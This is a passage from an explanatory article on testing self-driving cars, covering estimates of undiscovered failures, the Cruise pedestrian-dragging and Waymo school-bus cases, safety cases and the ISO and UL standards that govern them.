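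The industry has no settled way to choose the settings either. In *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people from seven Swedish companies that work on automated driving. The researchers found no universal method for identifying dangerous scenarios and report that assessment criteria were hard to define. They recommend combining expert knowledge, recorded data and automated search, because each has weaknesses.

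Coverage is most useful for finding gaps in testing. If no test includes a person lying on the road, the testers know what to try next. Coverage of 100% means only that they have tested everything on their own list.

### Failures seen exactly once

Ecologists counting species in a forest also can't see the ones they have missed, but if many of the species they found turned up only once, there are probably more to find. Marcel Böhme (2018) applied the same reasoning to software fuzzing in *STADS*, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species.

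Let n be the number of random tests and f₁ the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once. Then

chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure ≈ f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because a test run last would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test had revealed that kind. That is true of f₁ of the n tests, so the share that would have revealed something new if run last is f₁ / n.

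Suppose testers run 10,000 randomly generated street scenes and find 40 kinds of failure, six of which appear only once. The chance that the next scene reveals a new kind is about 6 in 10,000. Another thousand scenes would probably reveal fewer than one new kind on average, so changing the scene generator may be more useful than running more scenes.

If testing finds no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Testers can then count something more plentiful, such as the parts of the program that each input reaches. For ordinary software, the chance of reaching something new can serve as an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, assuming that a new bug comes with new behaviour. This assumption is weaker for a neural network, which can run the same code on two nearly identical pictures of a pedestrian and detect the pedestrian in only one.

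The formula also assumes random tests, so it can mislead when a search chooses tests based on earlier results. For example, a program might find a scene in which a car fails to brake for a cyclist, then try 50 small variations and get the same failure each time, so that the failure counts 51 times instead of once. If the program does this with every failure it finds, f₁ falls to zero, and the testers conclude that nothing is left to discover. The search may also be getting better at reaching rare cases, so its chance of finding a new failure may be higher than its early results suggest.

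Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimates designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer learns from its results. An engineer who relied on these estimates might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The researchers developed corrected estimates for such fuzzers, but a carmaker would have to check them again for its own search program. Testers could also run a separate random sample alongside the adaptive search and apply the formula only to that sample.

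Even a correct estimate applies only to the scenes the generator can produce. Two well-documented failures of American robotaxis involved situations that a test list could easily leave out.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the car braked hard but still hit her. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision. It often responded to side collisions by pulling the car out of traffic, so the car drove on with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Claims Journal (2024).

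Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal this weakness in advance. In the weeks after the crash, Cruise itself estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. More than a thousand reports can therefore provide a lot of evidence about how a car avoids people but almost none about what it does after hitting one.

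A targeted test could plausibly have caught the failure. After the crash, Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable situations to find out whether it could happen again, so its engineers had at least some way to study the problem. Someone would have had to think of a person lying in front of the car, and the test would have had to continue after the impact. A search that stops at the first collision, as many do, could find the crash but miss the dragging. The recalled software dated back to October 2021, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), so Cruise had two years to run such a test before the crash.

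Cruise wrote in its filing that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. That checks the update against the original case. The filing doesn't describe a new search for other collisions that the software might misclassify.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, prosecutors told Transport Topics, and no test of the car could have prevented that omission. In 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

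A company's record may look clean because it had few serious failures, or because it didn't describe them to the regulator. A company could test its reporting by staging a mock crash with a known sequence of events and checking whether every important detail reaches the person who writes to the regulator.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The change led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they might be in its way and drive on while its stop arm was still out.

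Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that opened NHTSA's Waymo investigation. Those miles couldn't reveal a fault that the company introduced later, in its August release. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

A test like the side-by-side search Lee and colleagues ran on ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, might have caught the problem. Waymo could have run the old and new releases through the same simulated encounters with buses and looked for any in which only the new release drove on. The simulated bus would have had to stay put long enough for the car to start treating itself as an obstacle. Waymo didn't say in its filing what tests it ran on the August release.

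Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The fix passed validation, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five violations may not yet have had the fix, since the installation took until 17 November.

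That explanation doesn't work for later incidents. By mid-January the Austin count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has published preliminary findings on one of these, from 12 January, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

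A test of the software alone might have counted that stop as a success. To test the whole service, Waymo could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the questions its remote staff receive, and measure how often the staff answer incorrectly. The November fix addressed one cause of vehicles passing school buses, but the January incident had at least one other cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Opening the review does not mean NHTSA found that the fix failed.

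The fact that most violations came after the fix is also weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. With invented figures of 10 violations in the two months before the fix and 15 in nine months of term after it, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The website Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA is keeping the real total confidential. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to calculate a rate.

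Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Here the 3/n rule is a reasonable guide, because these were ordinary journeys and not chosen tests. In January its chief safety officer spoke of thousands of school-bus encounters a week, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Suppose that there were 2,000 a week for 20 weeks of term, or 40,000 in all. If every violation led to a citation, the violation rate would be below about

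3 / 40,000 ≈ 1 in 13,000

with 95% confidence. If only one violation in ten led to a citation, the limit would be about 1 in 1,300. The record is encouraging, but its value depends on how many buses have cameras and how many recordings somebody checks.

Waymo's decisions while it was fixing the software are a separate matter from its testing. Its defect report to NHTSA lists the dates and the 12 citations it had linked to the fault. Waymo took 38 days from the first known incident to decide on an urgent update. The Austin school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road around the start and end of the school day, and was still asking in January. Waymo could have done this before it understood the fault. It did restrict its service for two later defects before it had a permanent remedy. It tightened its weather limits after finding that cars might drive into standing water,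 according to NHTSA, and cut back freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice.

### Attack results in a safety case

A safety case sets out each claim with its evidence and reasoning, which makes it easier to see what a failed attack supports. For SMIRK, one claim might be that no object lying in the lane makes the car brake at full power. A single valid counterexample disproves that claim, however many tests the car has passed.

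A claim about rates is harder to disprove. One piece of cardboard that sets off the brakes doesn't disprove a claim that false braking happens less than once in 10 million kilometres. The testers would have to estimate how often such objects turn up on roads. They should also write a separate claim about attackers, who can put the cardboard there as often as they like.

When a claim fails, engineers can repair the system, add a safeguard or narrow the claim. Narrowing is reasonable if it matches a real restriction on use, such as keeping the cars off freeways. It's a bad sign if the exceptions just restate the failures. The claim "SMIRK detects all pedestrians except male construction workers" may be accurate, but drivers can't limit themselves to roads without male construction workers.

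Tests that find nothing can increase confidence by removing specific doubts. In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) call such doubts "defeaters" and suggest judging confidence by how many the evidence has eliminated. A doubt may concern the claim itself, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other. In the cardboard example, somebody might know of an object that triggers the brakes, suspect that the test radar was faulty, or argue that three weeks of testing was too short. A clean test reduces the first doubt only to the extent that the other two have been resolved.

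The safety case should therefore record more than "no vulnerabilities found". A useful entry might state that two engineers with full knowledge of version 4.2 tried 600 objects in three weeks, that none triggered the brakes on more than one pass in twenty, and that the same team had earlier found eight of ten planted weaknesses. It should also list what the engineers didn't try. A reader can then make a rough estimate of the testing's sensitivity, use it in Bayes' rule to update the probability that a vulnerability remains, and see that the result applies only to version 4.2.

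### What the engineering standards ask for

AMLAS, a method published by the University of York in 2021 and used by Borg and colleagues for SMIRK, applies the safety-case approach to a machine-learning component. It has six stages: defining the component's scope, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage must produce evidence and a written argument for the safety case. The final verification data must be separate from the development data, and the people who assemble it should look for realistic ways the model could fail. This resembles adversarial testing, though AMLAS doesn't set a minimum effort for the search.

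ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. The 2022 edition divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk meets criteria they have set. They must also keep watching for new hazards after release. In Song and colleagues' description of an earlier version, the relevant scenarios include bad weather, poor roads and aggressive behaviour by other road users. Before October 2023, a pedestrian thrown under a robotaxi by another car was presumably an unknown hazardous scenario for Cruise. Developers can search for such cases as the standard requires and still not think of them.

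ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS is a provisional specification that ISO can issue before agreeing a full standard. This one requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data sets throughout their life, analyse how the system could fail, and verify and validate it. They must put the results into an assurance argument and monitor the system in use. It leaves developers to justify which tests are enough.

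UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, makes the safety case its main requirement. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark for attacks, but it calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. For example, a robotaxi company could claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If they then illegally passed three of the first 1,000, the company would have to reopen the claim, even if testing before release had found no problems.
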